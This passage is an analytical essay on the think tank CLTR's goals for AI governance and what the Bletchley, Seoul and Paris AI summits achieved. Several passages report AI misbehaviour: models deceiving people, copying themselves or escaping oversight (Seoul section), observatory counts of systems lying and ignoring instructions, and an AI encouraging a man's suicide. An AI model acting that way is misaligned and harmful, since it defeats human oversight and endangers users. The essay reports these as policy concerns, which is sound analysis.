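# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience on the Seoul and Paris AI summits

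## What CLTR wanted from governments when the summits began

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss how to handle artificial intelligence. The UK hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France the third in Paris in February 2025. Before the first summit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, was already advising the British government on what became the summit's main subject, the possibility of severe harm from the most advanced AI. Jess Whittlestone of CLTR later argued in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* that governments had become less interested in that subject by the time of the Paris summit. To judge her complaint, readers need to know what CLTR wanted from governments in 2023 and how much of it they agreed to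 at Bletchley.

CLTR, founded in 2020, works on extreme risks from AI and biology and on how governments manage risk in general. In spring 2024 it said on its website that much of its work consisted of workshops, briefings and reports for the UK government. It was then advising the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on regulating frontier AI and commenting on the Cabinet Office's draft assessments of chronic risks. Its known funders are mostly philanthropic bodies with an interest in catastrophic risk. The EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* page lists more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022. The Future of Life Institute, in *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* (2023), recommended a further $769,000. Open Philanthropy, in *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024), recommended £4 million over three years and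 offered to match up to £3 million that CLTR raised elsewhere. Whittlestone, who has a doctorate in behavioural science, was CLTR's head of AI policy when the summits began and had become its senior adviser for AI policy by November 2025. According to a profile in TIME, she spent much of 2023 briefing UK officials on the technical details behind AI policy.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley

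The summit was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 these were mainly large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. The UK Government gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples in its discussion paper for the summit.

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) recognises that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people misuse them on purpose or because the models behave in ways their developers did not intend and cannot control. It identifies cybersecurity and biotechnology as the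 fields of greatest concern.

The signatories planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and keep it current as models improved. Each country would also develop policies suited to the level of risk, with more openness from companies, better safety tests and more expertise inside government. The wording left countries and companies much discretion. Countries would collaborate "as appropriate" and could take different approaches, and the signatories encouraged companies to be transparent about dangerous capabilities but did not require it.

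Some governments and companies went further on the second day, according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They agreed that states should lead the testing of next-generation models before release, and the companies promised to support independent evaluation. The UK announced its AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body to test frontier models. All the countries present backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

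Participants left the harder questions for the next summits, in South Korea and France. Several thought governments would eventually have to turn voluntary commitments into law. One suggestion was that developers should in some circumstances have to prove a model safe before deploying it, and that the model should be presumed dangerous until they do. Another was that governments should test models early in training, well before they are ready for release.

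### The plan of August 2023

That August, CLTR had put its name to a briefing paper with a fuller programme, together with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Two CETaS researchers, Whittlestone, and two researchers then working with CLTR wrote it. A notice in the paper attributes its views to these five people alone, so it is good evidence of what CLTR's AI staff wanted but weaker evidence of either organisation's formal position.

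*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) said Britain was poorly prepared and warned that further delay could lead to widespread harm to individuals and groups. Alternatively, fear of AI risks could spread so widely that people would not adopt the technology, and the country would lose its benefits in areas such as health and transport. This second possibility gives a government that cares mostly about growth its own reason to work on safety, but the paper supported it less well. It gave examples of harm, including an OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on committing a robbery and predictive policing systems that can amplify bias in police data, but no comparable case of public fear keeping a useful system out of use.

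Janjeva and colleagues also thought the British government was sending mixed signals. Its white paper on AI regulation gave high priority to not stifling investment, while the prime minister and other senior ministers were talking abroad about AI safety. They attributed this to confusion about what the risks were and how to classify them, and they spend most of their paper trying to classify them.

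CLTR divided the life of an AI system into three stages: design, training and testing; first deployment and use; and longer-term spread through society. During training, a model might acquire the ability to help with cyberattacks, and someone might use that ability once the model is released. Over a longer period, the owners of the most successful systems might accumulate too much wealth and power. CLTR wanted policymakers to act at the stage where a risk first arises, since a dangerous ability left alone in training becomes harder to deal with after release. For the same reason, it did not think sector-by-sector regulation would be enough. Hospitals and power companies need their own rules, but if general-purpose models keep improving quickly, it may be impossible to predict everything that could go wrong in every sector. Some rules would therefore have to apply to developers before anyone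 knows how people will use their models.

Across these stages the paper sets three goals for policy. The first is visibility and understanding. The companies that build advanced models hold most of the information about what those models can do, and they often have little incentive to share it. The paper proposes that developers regularly report to government what a model is for, how much computing power went into training it, what data it learned from and how it performed on standard tests. Officials would keep the reports in a central register and use them to decide how far to trust each model. The paper favours this direct knowledge over rough proxies such as a model's size or the money behind it, because future models might learn more with fewer resources. It also calls for incident reporting, the systematic collection and analysis of AI accidents and misuse, to reveal patterns across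 cases that look unrelated when viewed individually.

The second goal is to spread good practice among developers. The paper's main proposal for frontier AI is to require an assessment of a model's likely impact before deployment and monitoring afterwards. The paper calls for government to write these requirements with industry and civil society. Companies and academics had produced most of the existing guidance, and critics complained that some of it served industry's interests and some was too theoretical to use. The paper also calls for clearer standards on which tests a developer should run and what results would show that a model is safe enough. If the standards don't specify results, a company can run every test and release the model whatever the outcome.

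The third goal is incentives and enforcement, because CLTR expected that promoting good practice alone would often not be enough. Its most ambitious measure was a government licence for developers, which could depend on the computing power a model needs, its tested capabilities or its intended use. Because licensing might take many years to set up, CLTR suggested registration as a first step. The government would collect basic information about who was training the most sophisticated language models and whether use of those models was likely to break export controls or other laws. Companies that handle civilian nuclear material and laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens already have to register. The recommendation asks policymakers only to "explore" licensing, registration and legal liability.

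The goals build on one another. Officials who know what models can do are in a better position to recommend good practice, and agreed practice gives regulators something definite to enforce. But governments might stop short of enforcement, because countries such as the UK cannot match the money and expertise of the leading companies. The paper suggests that this imbalance is arguably why governments find it easier to welcome voluntary commitments, referring to those that several American companies had made in July 2023.

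### From British policy to an international summit

Most of the paper concerns British policy, but CLTR did not think one country could achieve its three goals alone. An AI model built in one country may cause harm in another that had no say in its development. Countries may also cut corners to get ahead, and companies can exploit this by seeking concessions from governments eager for their investment. CLTR therefore applied the goals internationally as well. For visibility, it suggested a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to report on AI progress and its risks. For good practice, it wanted shared minimum standards in the highest-risk areas, with national variation elsewhere. For enforcement, it wanted institutions with enough expertise to monitor AI across borders and some power to penalise governments, and it named the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as one possible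 model. Britain would try measures at home first and then promote the ones that worked.

They asked less of the Bletchley summit itself. They wanted the UK to bring together a wide, international range of experts and members of communities that automation and AI were already harming. They also wanted the government's priorities for the meeting to reflect risks "big and small, near-term and long-term". That is a broader agenda than the one the UK chose, and a later summit that gave more time to present-day harms would not in itself have gone against the advice of CLTR's staff.

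Whittlestone was more demanding when she spoke for herself. She told TIME before the Bletchley summit that the White House's voluntary commitments were a good start, and that the summit could usefully seek steps from countries and companies towards real accountability and oversight, "not just relying on pinky promises". She also said she was almost worried that attention to extreme risks had gone too far, because inequality, threats to democracy and the concentration of power were getting less attention in British policy. The two points are connected, because voluntary safety testing may catch a model that helps with cyberattacks but does little about a company that has become too powerful.

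The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance lists CLTR as a confirmed attendee, along with groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which had concentrated on present-day harms. The UK therefore did a fair part of what Janjeva and colleagues had asked for on the range of attendees. CLTR later judged the year favourably but in general terms. In a November 2024 post about its annual report, reproduced on Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report* page, it called the UK "a world leader in AI safety" and added that a huge amount of work remained, but did not mention the summit.

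The 2023 goals can still be used to judge any summit by whether it helps governments see the risks, raises the standard of what companies do, and brings anyone closer to enforcing that standard. These criteria are drawn from the briefing paper, but CLTR did not publish them as a scorecard. A summit cannot fine a company or pass a law, so the most it can do about enforcement is get governments to commit to rules or set up institutions that could apply them.

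Bletchley made the most progress on the first question. AISI, the plan for testing before release and the scientific report all gave governments new ways to learn about frontier models, although access still depended on the companies' cooperation. The summit also made some progress on company practice. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published their safety policies in the week before it, and participants pressed all frontier developers to do more of this. Participants agreed that the world needed common, measurable safety standards but did not set any. On enforcement, governments placed no new obligations on companies and left with a list of proposals to take up again in Seoul and Paris.

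## Seoul, May 2024: voluntary promises and what governments could check

South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was smaller than Bletchley, and most of the meetings took place online, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). It nevertheless took up a question left over from November about when a developer should hold a model back. Sixteen companies voluntarily promised to set their own risk limits in advance and not to release a model that exceeded them.

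CLTR has no known public statement on the Seoul summit. It is not on the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) list of participants, although it was on the list for Bletchley. Its absence probably means little, since the Seoul list has only nine universities and civil society groups. CLTR's advice from 2023 and a paper it published a month after Seoul suggest what it would have looked for, but they don't show what it thought of the summit.

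### What companies and governments agreed

Most of the sixteen companies were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The others included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text they signed, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

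Each company agreed to publish, by the Paris summit, a safety framework explaining how it would handle severe risks. The framework had to set risk thresholds, at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable unless safeguards reduced it. The company would explain how it had chosen the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not deploy the model and, "in the extreme", would not develop it either.

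Companies kept a lot of freedom in setting the thresholds. They could define them by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use it, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had crossed them. The governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters would contribute "as appropriate". A company could change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

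Governments made a related promise in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, joined the discussions but did not sign. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the day the summit closed, said countries were agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. In the statement itself, ministers only "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify the points at which risk becomes severe without safeguards, and have "the ambition of developing proposals" before Paris.

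They were more specific about which abilities worried them. One was the ability to give meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups trying to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's ability or tendency to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Bletchley Declaration had mentioned biotechnology and loss of control only in general terms.

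The ministers' work also mattered for the companies' promise because, under the commitments, company thresholds should align with any relevant international agreement that the home government has joined. A threshold agreed by governments for help with biological weapons would have let outsiders compare each company's limit with it, rather than only with competitors' limits.

Leaders of ten countries and the EU also backed closer cooperation between AISI and similar institutes elsewhere. The publicity again went further than the text. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* page says leaders agreed "to launch" the first international network of institutes, while the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) expresses a "shared ambition to develop" one. The statement lists possible joint work, such as exchanging tests, sharing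 information about models and monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. Of everything agreed at Seoul, the statement came closest to the first of CLTR's 2023 goals, helping governments see the risks.

The agenda had already widened by Seoul. The word "safety" had been dropped from the summit's name, and *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders' declaration as published by the Australian Government, treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals. In the ministerial statement, innovation covers easier access to AI resources for small companies, wider use of AI in public services and more efficient chips, while inclusivity covers education and a fairer share of the benefits for developing countries. CLTR's staff had also wanted a broader agenda in 2023, but they were asking for more attention to present-day harms, and most of what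 Seoul added concerned growth and access. Safety still came first in the ministers' text and took up the most space. CSIS, a Washington think tank, said in *The AI Seoul Summit* that the meeting had kept up the momentum from Bletchley, which seems fair for the safety part of the programme.

### If a company finds a dangerous capability

Suppose one of the sixteen companies is testing a new model and finds that it could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Under the commitments, the company must assess such risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The words "as appropriate" allow a company to delay its first serious tests until the model is almost finished.

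The company then compares the result with its own threshold. A result above the threshold doesn't rule out release, because the threshold applies to the risk that remains after safeguards. The company might train the model to refuse questions about pathogens, add filters that block suspicious requests and tighten security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. It can release the model if it judges the remaining risk low enough, but otherwise it must hold the model back. The same company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough, possibly while a competitor is about to release something similar.

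The company would need to tell very few outsiders about the finding. Under the commitments, companies should be open with the public, except where publishing would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. A finding about biological weapons could easily and justifiably fall under the first exception. The company "should" still share the details with trusted parties such as its home government, "as appropriate", but the commitments set no deadline or format. Britain had co-hosted the summit and built the first AI safety institute, but none of the sixteen companies had its headquarters there. (Google DeepMind is in London, but Google was the signatory.) AISI would therefore depend on the company choosing to involve it.

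This weakness was known at the time. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* quotes a critical assessment of the voluntary system, under which outsiders need the companies' consent to access models. The same critics had interviewed evaluators, many of whom thought existing tests suited companies better than regulators or the public. Large companies had a commercial reason to put tests for performance and embarrassing failures ahead of tests for problems that might do more damage to society.

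The commitments create no inspector or penalty, and nobody could use them to compel the company to do anything. A home government could act only under some other law, and Britain had none aimed at the development of frontier models. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 history of British AI policy by the Oxford research centre GovAI, describes how Britain, unlike the EU, held back from regulating how companies develop these models. The remaining pressure was reputational, since a journalist or former employee who found out that the company had ignored its published framework could publicly ask why.

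### CLTR's proposal for incident reporting

The companies' promises mostly cover the period before a model's public release. In June 2024 CLTR published a proposal for the period after release, *AI incident reporting*, in which Tommy Shaffer Shane argued that the UK needed the kind of incident reporting that CLTR's staff had called for in 2023, so that ministers would stop learning about new harms from the news. The paper's summary does not mention Seoul, and the paper is connected to the summit only by subject and date. According to Verdict's *New report calls for UK government to implement greater AI safety*, CLTR released the paper ahead of the July general election in the hope that the next government would take it up.

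Shaffer Shane's model was aviation and medicine, where authorities collect reports of incidents and investigate them. He expected a similar system for AI to help regulators see whether their rules were working and correct them. He thought it could also help government respond quickly to a major incident, then look for root causes that might affect other sectors. Reports of small failures could give AISI early warning of larger ones.

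He opened by saying that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. The figure comes from a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as Computing reported in *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page, the database starts from press reports because many incidents never become public, and those in the media are likely to be only a small part of the total. But the database also covers a broad range of incidents. Computing's examples from that summer were a government algorithm that wrongly flagged about 200,000 people for possible benefit fraud, a fake video of Keir Starmer abusing his staff, and Network Rail's use of facial recognition on station passengers. None of these involved a frontier model getting out of control. The number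 is decent evidence that AI goes wrong often and in many ways, but weak evidence about the catastrophic risks discussed at Bletchley and Seoul.

The paper described four kinds of incident for which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had no central, up-to-date record. The first was failures in the most capable models, such as bias or systems acting against their users' intentions. The second was failures in the government's own use of AI, where a mistake could deprive someone of benefits or an exam grade. The third was misuse, including disinformation campaigns and attempts to develop biological weapons. The fourth was harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, which people may trust deeply and tell a lot about themselves. Shaffer Shane cited the case of a Belgian man whom an AI system had encouraged to end his life in 2023. He thought individual regulators would pick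 up some incidents but would probably miss the new kinds of harm from frontier AI.

He made three recommendations:

- The government should start reporting incidents in its own public services. He called this "low-hanging fruit", because officials could expand an existing scheme for publishing details of the algorithms they use.
- It should commission regulators, and consult experts, to find out where the worst gaps were.
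- The department should build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, perhaps beginning with a pilot database for the most urgent gap.

Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the investment firm OpenOcean, told Computing that the proposal made sense but that the comparison with aviation and medicine went too far. She argued that AI will be part of every sector, which makes each incident harder to track, and that a badly designed system could overload companies with paperwork. Her objection has some force against a system that tries to record everything, but less against these three steps, which start with the state's own algorithms and leave the rest until someone has identified the gaps.

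A more serious limitation is that none of the three would oblige a private company to report anything. In the biological weapon example, nobody has been hurt yet, so the discovery might not count as an incident. Incident reporting would help if the company later released the model and someone got past its safeguards, because officials would have a way to hear about it and a team to investigate. They would still need another way to learn about dangerous models before release.

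Progress since then has been slow. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found in November 2025 that nobody had yet put AI incident reporting widely into practice. CLTR has meanwhile begun collecting some of the information itself. The copy of its website on Longterm Wiki's *AI* page lists a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory", published in February 2026, which looks for cases of AI systems acting on their own in worrying ways. The observatory, which AISI funds, counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026 in which systems escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully, nearly twice as many as in June, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Some of that increase may come from heavier use of AI or better detection. Even so, these incidents are much closer to what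 ministers described in Seoul than most of the 10,000 were.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

There is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary commitments. Governments obtained them six months after Bletchley, far faster than any of them could have passed a law, and from companies in several countries that no single parliament could have reached. Freshfields noted that American and Chinese developers had both signed. Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed the promise to stop work on models that pose extreme risks. He told Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, that the commitments were an important step but would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Whittlestone had made a similar point the year before in a remark about pinky promises. On this view, Seoul should be judged partly by whether companies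 did what they said and partly by whether governments followed up.

The easiest promise to check is publication. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published frameworks since the summit. Sixteen companies originally signed the commitments and others signed later, so at least four of the original signatories must have been missing from the count. Meta's framework is dated February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, and xAI had only a draft by then.

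It's harder to say whether the frameworks are any good. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes how they generally work. The company names a dangerous capability, and a model that reaches it triggers further assessment and safeguards. This meets the wording agreed in Seoul, which allowed thresholds based on capability. But a company can set such a trigger without stating how much risk it will finally accept, and the decision to release the model depends on that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is deeply pessimistic about advanced AI, reviewed five of the frameworks. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* considered Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's the strongest but concluded that the whole industry was misjudging the danger. A reader who expects less trouble from AI would probably grade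 the same documents more kindly.

The promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous is the most important one and the hardest to verify. When a company releases a model, outsiders usually can't tell whether the model stayed well below the threshold or the company judged its own safeguards generously. Legislators have begun to address part of this problem by writing the frameworks into legal reporting requirements, which is roughly the sequence Bengio had in mind. Britain had not done this by September 2025. CLTR warned that month that the country's safeguards still relied heavily on voluntary commitments and that the government lacked the powers to step in during a crisis, the lawyer Tom Whittaker reported in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

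## Paris, February 2025: the concern that safety was losing its place

In Seoul, companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the third summit, which France hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025. Governments hoped to have proposals for shared risk thresholds by then. Many of the companies published their frameworks, but governments did not mention thresholds in their final statement.

CLTR itself has no readily available statement on the Paris summit or on Britain's refusal to sign the final text. It did continue working on what Seoul had started. Its 2025 report *Why Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Need to Include Risk Governance*, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is about the kind of document the companies were due to produce by the Paris summit. In December 2025 CLTR published a report on how Britain could strengthen its voice in international discussions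 of AI, which appears in Longterm Wiki's copy of CLTR's website. The clearest judgement on Paris from anyone at CLTR is Whittlestone's signed opinion article of November 2025.

### What changed

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" meant adoption of AI, and the new name marked a move away from the earlier focus on safety. The meeting was also much larger, with over 1,000 participants. The organisers divided the subject into five workstreams, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists as public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and "trust, safety and security". President Macron used the summit to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI, and RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* called it a successful fundraiser.

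Some of the French ideas were ambitious. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organisation that would set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. The organisation would have gone further towards enforcement than anything at Bletchley or Seoul, but Paris did not create it. The summit did produce something like the fund, a body called Current AI, which started with $400 million according to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*

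Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the final statement, according to the version the Prime Minister of Canada published. China signed it, though it had not signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. The signatories wanted wider access to AI, especially in developing countries, and more knowledge about its effects on jobs and energy use. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. On risk, they promised to keep addressing AI's threat to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see, and to continue work on transparency.

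The table sets the three texts side by side. The Seoul column combines the ministers' statement with the companies' commitments.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks named | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models escaping human oversight | None from frontier AI; the nearest is the risk to information integrity |
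| What the signatories say they will do | Build a shared scientific understanding; develop national policies suited to the risk | Ministers: work towards shared thresholds. Companies: set limits and hold back models that exceed them | Keep addressing information risks; continue work on transparency; support public-interest AI |
| Follow-up | Further summits in South Korea and France | Company frameworks and government proposals, both due by Paris | Four other AI events, a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel |

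All of this was voluntary, so Paris removed no legal duty, but it did drop the description of the danger and the deadline for acting on it. As the academic Ali Knott pointed out in *Paris AI Summit summary*, governments also left out the *International AI Safety Report*, the full version of the scientific study they had backed at Bletchley. Staff at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) commented on the interim version before Seoul, according to the organisation's *Our Work* page.

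The omissions were already present in a draft dated 30 January, so they were not a last-minute concession. Transformer's *Leaked* published the draft, and the campaigner Andrea Miotti complained at the time that it had nothing about the security risks of superintelligent AI.

### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", Computer Weekly reported, and urged Europeans to be more optimistic. The Americans seem to have objected to what the statement said. The Independent's *UK and US said to have not signed leaders’ declaration* (2025) mentioned reports that American officials disliked its wording about "sustainable and inclusive AI". Nothing suggests that they wanted stronger language on catastrophic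 risk.

Britain's explanation took longer to emerge. Downing Street first said that it could not agree to every part of the text and would sign only what was in the national interest, but did not specify its objections, according to OODA Loop's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. BusinessCloud reported that the government then told reporters the statement did not reflect British policy "on opportunity and security". Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, gives the reasons as national security and "global governance" in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). It thought that refusing to sign had damaged the country's standing on AI.

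The strength of the security objection depends on what the government meant by it. A note at the top of the statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". If British officials wanted the statement to cover military AI, they were asking for something they had not insisted on at Bletchley or Seoul. If they meant terrorists using AI to make weapons or criminals using it to attack computer networks, the objection had merit, because both earlier summits had dealt with such threats and Paris did not.

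The philosopher John Tasioulas gave a less flattering explanation in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. He attributed the refusal to a wish to stay close to the United States and a preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. The two explanations are compatible, since a government can want stronger words about biological weapons and fewer rules for companies. The phrase "opportunity and security" suggests that this government wanted both.

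### Whittlestone's diagnosis

Whittlestone uses the contrast between Bletchley and Paris as her main example of governments losing interest in AI safety. She takes only a few sentences over it, since most of her article is about what to do next. Her reasoning rests on three premises:

1. The summits were, at least officially, one series.
2. Their focus changed radically between November 2023 and February 2025.
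3. The causes may include changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of rivalry over AI progress.

The governments treated the summits as a series, and the Paris signatories praised the two earlier meetings by name. GovAI describes Bletchley as the start of a continuing effort to build consensus. But nobody had given the series a fixed purpose. The British government deliberately limited Bletchley to the safety of the most advanced models, as CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* explains. The French government was free to choose something else. After a fourth summit in Delhi, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) found that hosts still set the agenda and that the series had only an improvised secretariat. A change of theme may therefore reflect the host's priorities more than those of governments in general. Whittlestone partly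 allows for this when she calls the summits "ostensibly" the same series.

Her second premise is right about the leaders' statement, as the table shows, but less so about everything else that happened around the summit. The *International AI Safety Report*, the work of 96 experts with an advisory panel drawn from 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN, came out in time for Paris, and researchers and national safety institutes held their own meetings that week. In the notes, Knott asks how anything from these side events was supposed to get into what the leaders signed. The change was also more gradual than a comparison of the first and third summits suggests. The Seoul summit had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and One World Trust's *The AI Safety Summit process* argued before Paris that the move away from safety had begun in Seoul.

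Whittlestone offers her three causes as possibilities, without evidence, so it is worth checking how much each one explains.

New governments in Washington and London can account for Vance's speech and the missing American and British signatures, but not for the summit's choice of subject. The change of government explains the American position well. On 20 January 2025, the day he took office and three weeks before Vance's speech, President Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of risky systems to share safety test results with the government. Britain had changed government in July 2024, and Labour talked more about growth than its predecessor had. But France wrote the agenda, and Macron was its president during all three summits. Bouverot's proposals came from a French commission that reported in March 2024, before the Seoul summit and both elections.

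France and Britain both had priorities that competed with AI safety, but these did not always push safety aside. The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the January 2025 growth strategy, listed the AI Safety Institute among the country's strengths, alongside its universities and start-ups. It presented safety expertise as something that might attract business.

Rivalry is probably the best explanation of the French agenda. According to Neuillé's *From Safety To Action* (2025), Macron hoped the summit would promote French leadership in AI, and RUSI describes his search for a third way between American and Chinese dominance. CLTR's staff had warned in 2023 that governments eager for investment might give ground to AI companies. But there was also rivalry at the British summit at Bletchley that year. *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) recounts how Gina Raimondo, then US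 commerce secretary, used the summit to announce a separate American safety institute. Britain and the United States were then competing partly over who would lead on safety. By 2025 the competition was mostly over investment and adoption, and rivalry alone doesn't explain that change.

### The case that the change was welcome

Another possible cause, which Whittlestone doesn't list, is that many people thought Bletchley had chosen the wrong subject. MacCarthy (2025) titled his piece *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. eTrade for all published an analysis calling the new agenda "a leap forward" because it replaced speculation about the distant future with immediate problems. Tasioulas was disappointed by the summit as a whole, but in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* he welcomed the move away from existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability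 and the future of work.

These critics reasonably complain that Bletchley gave little attention to people who were already losing benefits or jobs because of AI in 2023. CLTR's own staff had also wanted present harms on the agenda. Paris did better on this on paper, and the signatories also said they wanted to avoid market concentration.

It is harder to argue that Paris did much for people suffering those harms. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), who are themselves wary of talk of existential risk, thought in *The Paris AI Summit* that its underlying message was deregulation. Participants quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* welcomed the wider debate but worried that they saw little to stop a few companies and countries from gaining still more control over AI. A government that wants fewer rules for AI companies won't necessarily be stricter about biased benefit systems than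 about biological weapons. There is a good case for broadening the agenda, but it doesn't require dropping severe risks. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) suggests covering both, with one track on advanced AI for the countries and companies that build it and another on themes chosen by the host.

### Whether a weaker text meant weaker action

Britain's interest in AI safety is especially hard to judge from summit texts. On 14 February 2025, three days after declining to sign in Paris, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In a statement to Parliament ten days later (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that AISI would concentrate on the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He promised that it would test models from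 any country and share the research with allies. He also cited the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that danger might come from the models themselves and not only from people misusing them. The new name therefore seems not to have marked another retreat from safety. Kyle's position was closer to the Bletchley Declaration than that of the governments that had signed in Paris, which lends some support to Britain's stated reason for refusing.

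AISI also continued its work, and in December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests in cybersecurity, software engineering, chemistry and biology. According to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025. CLTR had wanted governments to have this kind of knowledge in 2023.

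The institute's remit narrowed with its new name. Kyle said its work did not centre on bias or discrimination, which he left to other parts of his department. He also described the work as based on partnerships with developers, so Britain continued its testing without moving closer to enforcement. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the closer ties with the Ministry of Defence.

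The Paris text also doesn't reflect what other governments were doing. The EU signed it while regulating how companies develop frontier models. The United States gave up its access to developers' test results before the summit began. Whittlestone's concern is well supported for the United States, where policy weakened along with the rhetoric, but the summits alone are not enough evidence for a claim about governments in general.

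The weak text probably did the most damage to the work on thresholds, which no country can finish by itself. AISI and the OECD brought together experts from AI companies, the nuclear industry and aviation at the Paris summit to discuss thresholds, but the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that people do not yet agree on what the terms mean. AISI can measure how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, but governments would have to agree on how much help is too much, and after Paris they no longer had a deadline for doing so.

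## What CLTR proposes when governments are less interested

Whittlestone wrote her November 2025 article for people who want governments to act on AI safety when many would rather talk about growth. She suggests that they try to change politicians' minds, look for safety measures that politicians would want for other reasons, and prepare for interest to return. She suggests doing all three at once, with different organisations sharing the work, because she thinks doing everything would be a long shot for any one organisation. The article carries only her name, but CLTR has followed much of the same advice in its own reports since September 2025.

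### Better arguments and better evidence

Campaigners could try to change minds by explaining the risks to decision-makers directly, or to a wider public that might then put pressure on them. This assumes that important groups would care more if they knew more, which Whittlestone calls reasonable but limited. At the Paris summit, for example, leaders had a new scientific report on AI risks but left it out of their statement, so a lack of information was probably not the main problem.

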